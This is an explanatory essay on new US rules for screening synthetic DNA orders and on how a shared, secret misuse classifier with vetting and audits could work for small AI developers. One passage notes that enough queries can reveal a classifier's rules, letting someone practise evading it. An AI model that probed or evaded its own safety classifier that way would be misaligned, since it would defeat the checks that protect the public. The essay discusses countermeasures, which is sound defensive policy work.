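New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

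The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can keep skipping the checks and charging less. One that also serves federally funded buyers may screen only those buyers. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to every supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine them early in the new Congress.

According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped create SecureDNA, welcomed the policy but objected that it exempts sequences shorter than 50 letters. SecureDNA screens sequences as short as 30 letters, so a lower threshold would favour his own system, although Monrad and colleagues also want to screen shorter sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover DNA-making machines already in use.

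Funding is again the weak point. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the official list of worrying sequences, verify the screening tools and test suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the money would arrive in time. Esvelt expected universities' biosafety officers to have much more work, so part of the cost will fall on the buyers' institutions.

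The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures. IBBIS expected EU screening requirements in early 2027. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American laboratories.

### What vetted access would take

An AI developer cannot copy SecureDNA's method, because a hash system has to match exact pieces and people can phrase the same dangerous question in many ways. A classifier has to read the question. If a trusted body ran a secret classifier for many small developers, it would see some of their customers' conversations. It could avoid this by installing locked copies on the developers' own machines, but it would then have to protect those copies from theft.

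The host would also need to know who was using the classifier. Even a service that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can reveal its rules to someone who sends enough queries, so a criminal could register a fake start-up and practise evading it. The host could verify each applicant's identity and business, then limit the number of queries as SecureDNA's key servers do. Legitimate researchers would need a separate arrangement, such as SecureDNA's, which lets authorised laboratories use a physical security key to obtain sequences that it would otherwise deny.

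Audits are needed because a developer could join, advertise its membership and ignore the alerts. SecureDNA gives a supplier a signed and dated record that it checked an order against a particular version of the database. NIST will go further and test suppliers with simulated dangerous orders. An auditor could test an AI developer in the same way, by sending it test prompts and checking whether anyone acted on the results.

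Classified information makes all this more expensive. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and AI companies would share intelligence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, lists requirements that include secure buildings, secure computers and staff with security clearances. Clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, so the centre would also have to produce less classified versions of its findings, much as the NNSA did with its list. Export-control law is another obstacle because a developer that passes on weapons-related findings can face criminal liability.

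Only a government can grant security clearances, so it would have to pay for much of such a centre. Hersman suggests that AI companies lend staff, which would help the centre get people the government could not hire at public-sector salaries. Companies would expect something in return, such as protection from lawsuits, and would probably get early warnings too. Philanthropists are better placed to pay for unclassified parts, such as test sets and tools, as they have for DNA screening.

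The cost of admitting small developers can be estimated from GIFCT, which spends about $31,400 per member on support, excluding security vetting. At that rate, admitting fifty small AI developers would cost nearly $1.6 million a year, or about $260,000 for each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The Forum could add a shared detector to its resources on dual-use prompts, but its members would be paying to protect companies that it does not currently admit.

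Vetting the companies that run models for others would be cheaper. A cloud provider that hosts open-weight models for hundreds of start-ups could pass one set of checks, run the secret classifier on all their traffic and add the cost to its prices. Like a DNA supplier that screens its orders, it would have to compete with hosts that skipped the checks, unless a law or large customers required every host to pass them.
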